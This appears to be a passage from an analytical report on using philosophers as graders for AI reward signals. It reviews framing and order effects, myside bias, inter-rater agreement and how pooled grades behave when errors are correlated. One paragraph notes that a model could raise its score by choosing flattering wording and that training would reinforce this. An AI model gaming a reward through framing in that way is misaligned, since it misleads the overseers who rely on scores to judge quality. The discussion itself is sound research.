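The psychologist David Mandel suggests that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. On that reading, the safe program is better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact. The wording also had less influence on judgments about the second case participants saw, although the sentences could be misread in the same way.

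### Findings that failed to replicate

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether judgments about an action depend on who performs it. In one case, a captain is about to execute 20 villagers but will free the others if a visitor kills one of them. The visitor was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. In a second case, either "you" or "John" could divert a trolley. The researchers surveyed philosophers at a conference, 62 on the first case and 49 on the second. The undergraduate answers used for comparison in the trolley case came from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

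| Question | Who acts | Philosophers answering yes | Undergraduates answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is killing one villager obligatory? | You | 36% | 19% |
| | Jim | 9% | 53% |
| Is diverting the trolley permissible? | You | 89% | 65% |
| | John | 64% | 90% |

Philosophers and students were both affected, but in opposite directions, and it is hard to think of a good reason for either pattern. The samples were also small. If about half of the 62 philosophers saw each version, only about 14 in total thought the killing was obligatory. The original result may well have been a fluke. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later ran a larger experiment and found no clear effect of this kind in either philosophers or laypeople, and they mention another failed replication.

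Another finding is in doubt. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order of the cases influenced philosophers' principles as well as their verdicts. After seeing Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. That would be worrying, because philosophers would be adjusting their principles to fit verdicts that depended on the order. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the other direction. However, only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few for a good test.

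The 2015 experiment still found some sign that philosophers adjust their principles to fit their verdicts. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, a case in which pulling a lever drops the victim through a trap door. Later, 32% of the philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Other academics showed no detectable difference. If philosophers are better than other people at finding principles to fit their verdicts, a grader's written reasons might make an unstable verdict seem more considered than it was.

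### Where philosophers did better

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) compared moral philosophers with laypeople on five possible biases. In one case, a shark is swimming toward five swimmers, and a man on a pier can divert it by making a noise, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that the man should make the noise. For some, the claim ended with "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and for others it ended with the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'.

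The choice between "saved" and "die" in a case like the disease problem also affected philosophers less than laypeople, though it still affected them. In a discussion below the article, Wiegmann said that this advantage would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but the philosophers' advantage in the shark case would not. Averaged over all five cases, the wording affected both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them.

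Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage in the disease problem, but they compared philosophers with other highly educated people. Perhaps graduate education in any subject helps a little, or one of the results is due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may be less biased in some situations, but that only experiments can show which ones. A developer therefore can't assume that philosophers will resist a new kind of bias just because they resisted another.

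Horvath and Wiegmann had earlier tested judgments about knowledge. Specialists in the theory of knowledge did better than laypeople on a case about a coin flip. Only 4% of them agreed that a little girl knew the outcome, compared with 34% of laypeople. But the specialists disagreed with their own textbooks about another kind of case. In the standard version, a man looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and believes that he is looking at a barn. Reference works describe broad agreement that he doesn't know it, but the specialists tended to say that the person did know in cases with the same structure.

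A developer could therefore get opposite labels from specialists and from the literature they wrote. Either the published consensus was never as broad as it seemed, or specialists judge such cases differently when they don't recognize them. If they do, their answers to familiar cases might partly reflect what they remember reading.

### Personality and free will

Philosophers' judgments may also depend on their personalities, not just on the order and wording of the questions. Psychologists had found that, among laypeople, extraverts are somewhat more likely to be compatibilists, who think that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) asked whether expertise removes this link.

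The researchers gave German participants a personality questionnaire, a story about a world where earlier events determine everything, and a ten-question test on the free will debate. The test added a point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, so guessing didn't help. Knowledge of the debate explained 9% of the variation in judgments about free will. Warmth, a component of extraversion, explained about another 5% after accounting for knowledge. This is a correlation of about 0.22, roughly as strong as the link in laypeople.

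This is weaker evidence about professional philosophers than the word "expert" suggests. The test was so hard that philosophy graduate students averaged only 2.9 out of 10 in a separate trial. People who knew more about the debate were also less likely to be compatibilists, whereas the PhilPapers Survey found that most professional philosophers are compatibilists. Yaden and Anderson found no significant link between professional philosophers' extraversion and their views on free will, though they could have missed a weak one.

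### The expertise defense

Most participants in the first experiments on intuitions were students. Many philosophers replied that students' intuitions didn't matter, just as we don't test mathematics by asking beginners whether a proof looks right. On this view, called the expertise defense, trained philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's and less sensitive to irrelevant details.

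Jonathan Weinberg and three co-authors answered in 2010 that the defense depends on factual claims its supporters had not tested, namely that philosophers' intuitions differ from laypeople's and are better. Training might give philosophers better concepts, better theories or better thinking skills, but research on other kinds of experts gave Weinberg and his colleagues reasons to doubt all three.

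The later experiments on order and framing count against the claim that philosophers are much less sensitive to irrelevant details than laypeople. But some defenders make the more modest claim that philosophers' intuitions are more accurate overall, even if irrelevant details influence them just as much. This could be true. Suppose changing the order of the cases raises the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 90% among philosophers and from 40% to 60% among laypeople. Both groups shift by 20 points, but the philosophers are right much more often in either order.

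Tobia and colleagues accept that this is possible but ask for evidence. Such evidence would be hard to provide, because researchers would need a way to check moral claims without relying on intuitions in order to count correct verdicts. Most methods that philosophers find attractive rely on intuitions.

Kauppinen offers a different defense in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, arguing that first reactions to isolated cases are a poor test of expertise with thought experiments, because that expertise involves considering a scenario in its theoretical context and alongside other relevant cases. That seems reasonable, since a philosopher writing a paper might spend months on a case, and colleagues would then criticize the result. But a developer who pays for thousands of quick ratings is getting judgments closer to those the experiments measured. If Kauppinen is right, the developer should collect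 fewer ratings and give philosophers more time and context for each. The 15-second delay in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

### Learning without feedback

Another argument against the expertise defense is that experience doesn't always improve judgment. Chess players and weather forecasters outperform beginners, but long-term political forecasters, stockbrokers and clinical psychiatrists often don't. Psychologists attribute much of the difference to feedback. Chess players soon find out whether a move was a mistake, and weather forecasters can check yesterday's prediction against today's weather. A parole expert may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner committed another crime, or never find out.

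Philosophers seem to be in an even worse position. The philosopher Steve Clarke compares them with nurses. A nurse who suspects that a patient is about to have a heart attack will soon find out, and can learn from the result. But no event shows philosophers that an intuition about knowledge was wrong. Teachers, referees and colleagues give them plenty of feedback, but those people learned in the same way. If they share a mistake, they will pass it on to the next generation.

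Philosophers' confidence in their expertise doesn't settle whether their judgments are reliable. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, most of whom believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. But Weinberg and colleagues point out that experts in many respected fields believe they get enough feedback, and research has shown that some of them are wrong.

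Bach (2019), in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, examined whether this argument really carries over to philosophy. Bach doesn't defend intuitions directly. The question is whether professional philosophers generally produce more accurate theories than beginners do, and Bach reconstructs the argument that they don't as follows:

1. Philosophers' theories are more accurate than beginners' only if philosophers get direct feedback on their theories.
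2. They can get such feedback only if they can recognize an accurate theory.
3. They can't recognize one.
4. So their theories are not more accurate than beginners'.

The third premise has no parallel in the research on other experts, such as political forecasters and stockbrokers, so that research can't establish it and critics need another reason to believe it. Political forecasters know what would prove them wrong, even if they have to wait for it, whereas two philosophers who disagree about whether the mind is physical typically expect the same future events and disagree about what would count as evidence.

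Bach thinks the third premise seems obvious mostly because philosophers disagree so much about which theories are accurate. But this disagreement doesn't show that none of them can tell, because one philosopher may know something that the profession as a whole doesn't, as Chalmers also pointed out. Bach compares philosophers to jazz musicians, who can't play the flute as a group, though some of them play it very well.

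Bach also suggests how some philosophers might have learned to recognize accurate theories. Everyone makes up theories about everyday matters, such as how mice are getting into the basement, and soon finds out whether they were right. People could learn from this that successful theories tend to be simple and explain a lot, and philosophers could then look for the same qualities in theories about the mind or morality. Bach assumes without argument that these qualities are signs of truth in philosophy, which some philosophers deny.

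Bach concludes that research on other experts doesn't justify general skepticism about philosophers, and that philosophers' theories are generally better than beginners'. But Bach admits this isn't guaranteed, because bad training or trends in the profession could have made philosophers worse at recognizing good theories. Even if some philosophers are much more reliable than beginners, philosophers may not be more reliable on average. Suppose beginners are right 40% of the time, a tenth of philosophers are right 80% of the time, and a misguided education has reduced the rest to 35%. Philosophers would then be right 39.5% of the time on average, slightly less often than beginners.

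Even if Bach is right, a developer can't easily use philosophers' judgments about theories as a reward signal. On Bach's account, some philosophers judge theories more reliably than others, and nobody has an uncontroversial way to identify the reliable ones. If they are a minority, a majority vote could go against them. Bach is more confident about skills such as using logic and drawing distinctions, because teachers can correct students' mistakes in them. But these skills don't guarantee true conclusions, just as doctors trained to apply a treatment perfectly won't cure anyone if the treatment doesn't work.

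### What a developer can randomize

Showing every grader the cases in the same order creates a shared error. Giving each grader a random order turns that into random error, which averaging can reduce. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, Switch would have scored 3.2 if it were always shown first and 4.2 if it were always shown second. Random orders would produce about 3.7. The order accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ratings of Switch, so randomizing would add little noise. Randomizing would prevent the order from favoring some cases over others, but it wouldn't show that 3.7 is the right score.

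The wording of a developer's questions has the same kind of effect, and the consequences can be more serious. If a reward model learned from philosophers' choices in the disease problem, the gamble would score ln(79 / 21) ≈ 1.3 points higher than the safe program with the "die" wording, but ln(68 / 32) ≈ 0.8 points lower with the "saved" wording. If half of the philosophers saw each version, about 56% would choose the gamble, and it would lead by only about 0.2 points. A near tie seems sensible, since both programs save 200 people on average.

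Wording is much harder to randomize when it is part of the answer being graded. A model that recommends the safe program could raise its score by writing that 200 of the 600 people will be saved rather than that 400 will die, and training would reinforce that choice. The developer could rewrite each answer in several ways and show graders a random version. But rewriting could also remove a careful distinction or a well-chosen example, which help make a philosophical answer good.

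Assigning answers to graders at random would stop all the extraverts from grading the same answer, but the scores would still depend on the personalities and education of the graders in the pool.

Nor can these experiments detect a mistake that philosophers make in every condition, such as judging Switch too harshly whichever case comes first.

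## Whether philosophers agree more on arguments than on conclusions

Philosophers often admire arguments whose conclusions they reject. An atheist might teach an argument for God's existence because its mistake, if it has one, is hard to find. If philosophers generally judge arguments separately from their conclusions, a developer could avoid many of the disagreements in the PhilPapers Survey by asking graders to reward good reasoning whether or not they accept the conclusion. Moral realists and anti-realists might then give an essay the same grade.

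Many proposals for using philosophers as graders rely on the possibility that philosophers agree more on arguments than on conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, defend this idea with the example of utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can probably still agree that trolley problems raise a more central objection to it than puzzles about infinite well-being do, and that these puzzles barely matter if its defender is only talking about a finite world.

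Cooper and colleagues add that philosophers on both sides of a debate often recognize the same arguments as important. This is weaker support than it seems, because a grader has to judge how good an argument is, and two philosophers can agree that an argument is important while one thinks it succeeds and the other thinks it is an instructive failure.

### Grading critiques instead of positions

Cooper and colleagues also measured how closely graders agree. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, the mind, politics and AI safety, and scored each from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including centrality (how much the text's position depends on the claims the critique attacks) and strength (how far the critique refutes those claims). The product of these two scores measures how far the critique refutes the whole position.

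Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that refuted X would lower this to 50%, a relative reduction of one third, so its centrality is about 0.33. If the critique only halved the chance of X, its strength would be 0.5, and centrality times strength would be about 0.17. This matches the effect on Z, whose chance would fall from 75% to 62.5%, a relative reduction of about 17%.

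In principle, these instructions let graders set aside their own views. A grader who has always rejected the position must imagine finding it compelling and then ask how much the critique should change their mind.

One text contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three graders gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the premise that all her beliefs are true is itself a moral claim, because it amounts to saying that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The same graders gave this critique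 0.95, 1 and 1.

The graders agreed less about a critique of a text claiming that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three other graders gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The graders differed about how compelling the comparison is.

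Cooper and colleagues measured how far apart two graders were by combining the gaps between their scores into one number, with half the weight on the overall score. For the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, this combined gap averaged about 0.14. It was 0.02 for the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia and 0.40 for the critique about freedom.

A group of the graders rated 52 critiques separately, then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours, trying to change their scores only for reasons to do with the arguments. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, graders closely agreed on a critique's strength even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

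This is encouraging, but there were only six graders, four of whom had co-authored the dataset, and other philosophers might not share their standards. The gap of 0.14 isn't corrected for chance. The average overall score was just over 0.3 and many of the critiques were plainly weak, so two graders could give similar scores without agreeing about which of the better critiques were best. Cooper and colleagues also didn't measure how closely the same graders agreed about the conclusions, so we can't say that they agreed more about the arguments.

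Graders disagreed more because they interpreted texts differently than because they held different opinions. They often disagreed about what an author was trying to show, or whether the author had already allowed for the objection. They also disagreed about how much background knowledge to use. For example, one author argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find this view compelling, but it has well-known problems, and the graders couldn't always agree on how much such problems should lower a score.

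### Rigor, originality and significance

Some journals and funders ask referees to score several qualities separately. If arguments were unusually easy to judge, we would expect referees to agree more about rigor than about originality or significance. In *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, Thelwall and Hołyst (2023) tested this with theoretical physics papers, where referees can usually follow the whole argument and share much of the mathematics. The table compares their intraclass correlations with others that they and Lee collected.

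| What the referees judged | Rigor or method | Originality | Significance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SciPost Physics*, theoretical papers | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
| *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* | 0.27 | – | 0.33 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
| An interdisciplinary conference | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
| *Developmental Review* | – | 0.11 | 0.23 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
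| Educational psychology | 0.23 | – | 0.12 | Lee |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 0.19 | – | 0.28 | Lee |
| Australian grants | 0.15 | 0.17 | – | Lee |

Referees sometimes agreed more about rigor than about significance and sometimes less, though in physics the difference was only 0.01. Agreement wasn't high when referees rated the parts of quality separately, either. For the Australian grants, they agreed slightly less about each part than about the proposal as a whole, for which Lee reports agreement of 0.19 to 0.21.

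None of these referees were judging philosophy. But Thelwall and Hołyst suggest that physicists disagree partly because they differ on which assumptions are valid, and that is likely to be a bigger problem in philosophy.

Scores on different criteria may also be less independent than they look. In the physics data, a referee's scores for originality and significance correlated at 0.63, while two referees' scores for originality correlated at only 0.36. The statistics differ slightly, but a referee's significance score seems to predict that referee's originality score better than another referee's originality score does. Original papers may in fact be more significant, or referees may form a general impression that influences every score. In the latter case, scores on a rubric with ten criteria would mostly reflect that one impression.

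Experts who rate arguments directly don't seem to agree much more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists results from Wachsmuth and colleagues, who had seven experts rate the quality of arguments. Their agreement, measured by alpha, which we can read like kappa, was at most 0.22. The two experts who agreed most reached only 0.35 to 0.39.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports similar results when experienced forecasters rated the written reasoning behind predictions. Across 850 pairs of raters, the average kappa was 0.24 on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, it fell to 0.12, so a developer who replaces detailed marks with pass or fail may lose useful information. Two AI models reached a kappa of 0.56 when they looked for specific patterns in the reasoning. Narrow questions may produce more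 consistent answers, but a checklist can easily leave out what makes an argument insightful.

Philosophy essays marked by two people would be better evidence. Many universities mark essays this way, but published agreement figures for philosophy are hard to find. Lee's figure of about 0.6 is for essay marking in general. Philosophers might agree as much on first-year essays, which range from confused to excellent, but much less on essays by professionals.

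### Philosophers on funding panels

People in other fields can agree about good work without a proof checker. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how academics judge research proposals, using 81 interviews about five fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences. *Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher* (Lamont 2009) describes history as a field with a strong consensus based on a shared sense of good craftsmanship. Economists also tend to agree, but Lamont attributes this to their shared use of mathematics.

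The panels found it harder to agree on the value of philosophy proposals. In an interview quoted in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry 2009), Lamont says that the officials who run the competitions see philosophy as a "problem discipline". Philosophers didn't think other academics were qualified to judge their work, and the others often saw this as misplaced superiority. Panel members also complained that philosophers couldn't explain why their research mattered.

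The conflict on these mixed panels was largely between philosophers and panelists from other fields, so a panel of only philosophers might have agreed much more. Lamont also reports that philosophers see dispute as a defining feature of their field. But people can argue constantly about conclusions and still share a sense of what a good argument looks like, as opposing lawyers do. Lamont's interviews don't establish whether philosophers have a shared sense of craftsmanship like historians'.

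### When the conclusion affects the grade

The optimistic claim also requires philosophers to judge an argument without being influenced by its conclusion. Most people find this difficult even in simple logic. For example, many people would accept the argument "All birds need water. Sparrows need water. So sparrows are birds," even though the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The mistake is easier to see if we replace "sparrows" with "cats". Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, and "myside bias" for the related tendency to judge arguments more favorably when they support our own side.

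In three studies of political arguments, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019, *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*) found that both liberals and conservatives had trouble recognizing valid arguments against their views and invalid arguments for them. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) reports four more studies, in which people's ideology affected their judgments of arguments about politics but not of arguments on other subjects. This suggests that the bias wasn't due to some people being worse at logic in general. Paying participants for correct answers didn't reduce the bias, so paying graders more may not fix the problem.

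*The Psychologist* reports that the effect was modest when Čavojová and colleagues tested it with arguments about abortion. But philosophers mostly write informal arguments, where the bias may be worse. *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation* (2024) tested 138 people on formal and informal arguments and found more myside bias in the informal ones.

Philosophers have far more practice with arguments than most participants in these studies, but the evidence that training helps is mixed. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, review earlier experiments on teaching people logic. Just telling people to consider whether the conclusion had to follow didn't reduce belief bias. A fuller explanation reduced but didn't eliminate it. In the abortion study, people with some training in logic were more biased than the others,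 and the researchers weren't sure why.

Selecting graders who seem open-minded may not reduce myside bias. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, people who score well on tests of open-minded thinking are less prone to most biases, but several studies found little or no relationship between these scores and myside bias.

For a small experiment reported in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, Tobia recruited 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology through a blog about the philosophy of religion. They were shown two arguments about a being with "maximal greatness", which must exist necessarily and be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Both arguments assume that anything possibly necessary is necessary. One adds that such a being is possible, and concludes that it exists. The other adds that there is possibly no such being,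 and concludes that it doesn't exist.

Participants said whether each argument was valid and rated its strength from 1 to 10. Among theists, 88% judged the argument for God valid, but only 65% judged the argument against God valid. The table shows how much stronger each group rated the argument for God.

| Group | Average strength of the argument for God minus the argument against |
|---|---|
| Theists | +2.4 |
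| Agnostics | +0.4 |
| Atheists | −1.2 |

Only about ten of the participants were atheists, so their average could easily be due to chance. The smaller gap in their validity ratings, about 10 points, doesn't show that they were less biased than the theists.

Some of the difference in strength ratings could be rational. If an argument is valid, meaning that its premises guarantee its conclusion, nobody can consistently be more confident that all the premises are true than that the conclusion is. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that God exists can give the premises of a valid argument for God at most a 20% chance of all being true, while someone who is 90% sure can go up to 90%. A theist who rates the argument for God as stronger may just be applying this rule. But the rule can't explain why more theists judged one argument valid, because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises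 are true.

The influence can also run the other way. De Cruz had earlier found that theists who work in philosophy or theology rate familiar arguments for God more highly than their atheist colleagues do. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Doxastic biases and arguments for religion and other things* points out that this is partly what we should expect, since people who find those arguments strong are less likely to be atheists.

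A developer could try to keep philosophers' views about a conclusion from affecting their grades by asking them only whether each step of the argument follows from the last. But someone would still have to judge the premises, and philosophers' disagreements are usually about premises.

### Questions for referees

Richard Yetter Chappell has suggested a different solution in the Daily Nous post on referees who reject papers because they can think of objections. Chappell would still ask referees how convincing a paper's arguments are, but would also ask whether most experts would share that verdict or could reasonably disagree, and how likely the paper is to change the mind of a reasonable, well-informed person who is undecided.

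In a comment on the post, Sydney Penner explains why referees might overweight objections even if they don't think a good paper has to be immune to them. Spotting an objection often takes little knowledge beyond the paper itself, so a referee can be confident about it. Judging whether a paper is original requires wide reading, and Penner has often admired a paper and later found others that said much the same thing. Philosophers who grade AI output outside their specialty would have the same problem. Chappell admits that nobody knows how much influence the habit of counting objections has.

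The question about an undecided reader resembles Cooper and colleagues' instruction to imagine finding a position compelling. A moral realist and an anti-realist would both estimate the same thing, so they could agree without either changing sides. However, they might imagine different readers. Cooper and colleagues tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but they acknowledge that their own intuitions still influenced their scores.

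Chappell puts even more weight on whether a paper is interesting and original, and on whether it is likely to be influential, cited, taught and still remembered in a century. These criteria may help a journal choose papers that people will want to read. They would be risky as a reward signal, because a grader who predicts what other philosophers will cite is partly predicting what will be fashionable.

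### Matched arguments for opposite conclusions

A larger and more varied version of Tobia's experiment could show how well philosophers judge arguments separately from their conclusions. Researchers would write pairs of arguments for opposite conclusions, such as moral realism and anti-realism, and match them for structure, length and style. In some pairs, both arguments would contain the same deliberate flaw, such as a key word that changes meaning halfway through. Each grader would see only one argument from a pair, since seeing both would reveal the experiment's purpose. Researchers would survey the graders about their own views weeks earlier.

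Graders would say whether the conclusion follows, identify any flaw, estimate how far the argument should move an undecided reader, and give an overall grade. They would also say how plausible they found the premises, so that researchers could tell reasonable doubt about a premise from a mistake in judging the reasoning.

Graders should find the planted flaws equally often in arguments on both sides, as in the earlier test for indoctrination. For the optimistic claim to hold up, a realist and an anti-realist should also agree about an argument's quality as closely as two realists do, and much more closely than the same graders agree about the conclusions, measured on a comparable scale. If graders failed either test, their grades for reasoning would partly reflect their opinions about the conclusions.

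Suppose 70% of graders are realists and the rest are anti-realists, and each grader catches 60% of the flaws in arguments for their own side and 80% of the flaws in arguments for the other side. On average, they would catch 66% of the flaws in realist arguments (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80) and 74% of the flaws in anti-realist arguments (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60). Training on their grades would then give flawed realist arguments an advantage. If the graders were evenly split, both figures would be 70%.

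The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If 100 philosophers each read five flawed arguments for their own side and five for the other, chance would typically move the difference between the two detection rates by only about 3 points, so a 20-point gap would be obvious.

Matching the arguments would be harder. Critics could say that one of Tobia's arguments is better than the other. Tobia replies that this wouldn't explain why ratings varied with participants' religious beliefs. Researchers could test each pair of arguments on undecided philosophers and drop any pair in which one argument seemed stronger.

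Philosophers might spot planted flaws impartially but rate premises according to their own views. In that case, a developer could use their judgments to penalize bad reasoning on any side of a debate, but would have much less reason to trust them to choose between two well-reasoned essays that start from different premises.

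## Pooling many judgments when the errors are shared

Philosophers probably disagree too much for a developer to rely on any one of them. The developer could instead hire several and average their scores. How well this works depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that one philosopher's mistake doesn't change how likely another is to make a similar one.

### When errors are independent

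The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average score. If a single grader's scores have reliability a, the average of n graders' scores has reliability

n × a / (1 + (n − 1) × a)

If a is 0.30, close to what Bornmann and colleagues found for journal referees, two graders reach 0.60 / 1.30 ≈ 0.46, and ten reach 3.0 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81.

Voting can work just as well. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem assumes that the voters' errors are independent and that each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

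By the same arithmetic, pooling makes the result worse when voters do worse than chance. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that even when independent voters differ in accuracy, the majority of a very large group is almost certainly right if their average accuracy is above 50% and almost certainly wrong if it is below.

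The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and some philosophers would deny that moral questions have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), this requirement doesn't commit anyone to moral realism, because moral facts that a society had constructed would satisfy it as long as they existed before the vote.

### A hundred graders who count as five

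Now suppose that the graders' errors are correlated. Let v be the variance of each grader's error, which measures how large the errors typically are, and let r be the correlation between any two graders' errors. The variance of the sum of n errors is n × v, plus r × v for each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs of graders. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average error = v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

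With m independent graders, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders, which is the number of independent graders whose average would be equally accurate:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 100 graders' errors correlate at 0.2, they count as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8 independent graders. The first 20 count as 4.2, so the other 80 add very little. The effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here, however many graders the developer hires.

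A developer can't calculate r from philosophers' scores alone, because it would have to know the correct scores to tell how much of each score was error.

### Insight and taste in the same score

Suppose philosophers grade a set of essays. Differences in insight between the essays explain 15% of the variation in scores, a taste that all the graders share explains another 15%, and random error explains the remaining 70%. Assume the shared taste, perhaps for a fashionable style, is unrelated to insight.

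Two graders' scores then correlate at 0.30, because insight and taste both make them agree. The correlation between one grader's scores and insight is the square root of 0.15, or about 0.39. Averaging n graders' scores shrinks only the random part, so

correlation with insight = √(0.15 / (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.70 / n))

| Graders | Reliability of the average | Correlation with insight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
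| 2 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With enough graders, the pooled score becomes almost perfectly reliable, but half of its variation still comes from taste. In a single grader's scores, taste makes up 15% of the variation, and taste and random error together make up 85%. The graders' errors therefore correlate at 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18, which limits the effective number of independent graders to about 5.7, however many are added.

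A developer who checked the scores would see nothing wrong. Two separate panels of 50 graders would produce averages that correlate at about 0.96, because both panels have the same taste. The result would be identical if insight accounted for all 30% of the shared variation, or for none of it:

| Insight | Shared taste | Agreement between two graders | Highest possible correlation with insight |
|---|---|---|---|
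| 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |

As with journal referees' verdicts, a developer could tell these cases apart only with evidence other than the scores, such as how often the graders catch deliberately planted mistakes.

### Smith's case against trusting agreement

Smith argues that we can't use Condorcet's theorem to infer that a view most philosophers accept is probably true, because we lack good reason to think that their average chance of being right is above 50% on many questions. Without such a reason, Smith argues, their agreement gives us no reason to believe the answer they agree on.

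The doubt comes from myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Smith cites evidence that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias, so philosophers who start with a strong opinion will probably keep it. Whether most of them end up right then depends on how many started out right.

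For example, suppose philosophers who start with the right view have a 90% chance of ending with it, and those who start with the wrong view have a 20% chance of switching to the right one. If 60% start out right, the average chance of ending up right is 62% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20). If only 40% start out right, it is 48%. A large enough group of independent voters would almost certainly reach the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. Smith points out that we can't tell which case we are in without already knowing the answer.

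An optimist could reply that myside bias mostly affects questions on which people already have strong convictions, such as whether there is a god. Few people have strong feelings about the rules of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity) before they study it, so agreement there may be better evidence. Smith accepts this in principle but warns that students can become attached to abstract views early, especially where their teachers take those views for granted. Still, the optimist's point gives developers a reason to ask narrow questions, such as whether one objection succeeds, rather than which theory of ethics is true.

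Philosophers also sometimes give up views they are famous for defending. Frank Jackson, for example, later rejected his own argument that the mind is not purely physical. Smith replies that myside bias is only a tendency and may explain why such conversions are rare.

An optimist could add that if bias made agreement worthless, scientists' agreement would be worthless too. Smith answers that observations can eventually force scientists to give up a theory, such as the 18th-century theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Philosophers often disagree even about what counts as evidence. But this is a difference of degree, since counterexamples also forced the logical positivists to keep revising the verification principle.

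The optimist's best reply, I think, is missing from this list: we don't need to be sure that philosophers do better than chance.

Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that philosophers are right 60% of the time on some question, and a one-third chance that they are right only 40% of the time. If a large, independent group of them agreed on an answer, it would have about a two-thirds chance of being correct, so their agreement would be weak evidence for the answer. Smith could ask what justifies the two-thirds figure, and the optimist would need a better justification than philosophers' confidence in themselves.

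Smith is less worried about independence, arguing that philosophers read and influence each other but rarely adopt a view just because a leading figure holds it, and that journals reward them for saying something new. This seems too optimistic, because people can make the same mistakes without copying anyone.

### Which kinds of dependence do harm

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks many economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. Their errors can still be correlated. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong together. The same could happen if they all rely on the same faulty theory, or even if the weather gives them all headaches. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in the 1990s that shared information typically makes votes correlated even when voters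 don't influence each other. He also proved that a very large group can still be almost certainly right if the average correlation is low enough.

In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann sort the causes of people's opinions by whether several people share them and whether they provide evidence about the truth. Applied to philosophers grading essays, the distinction looks like this:

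| Influence on the grades | Example | What averaging does |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's merit | It exposes a real mistake | Preserves it, as it should |
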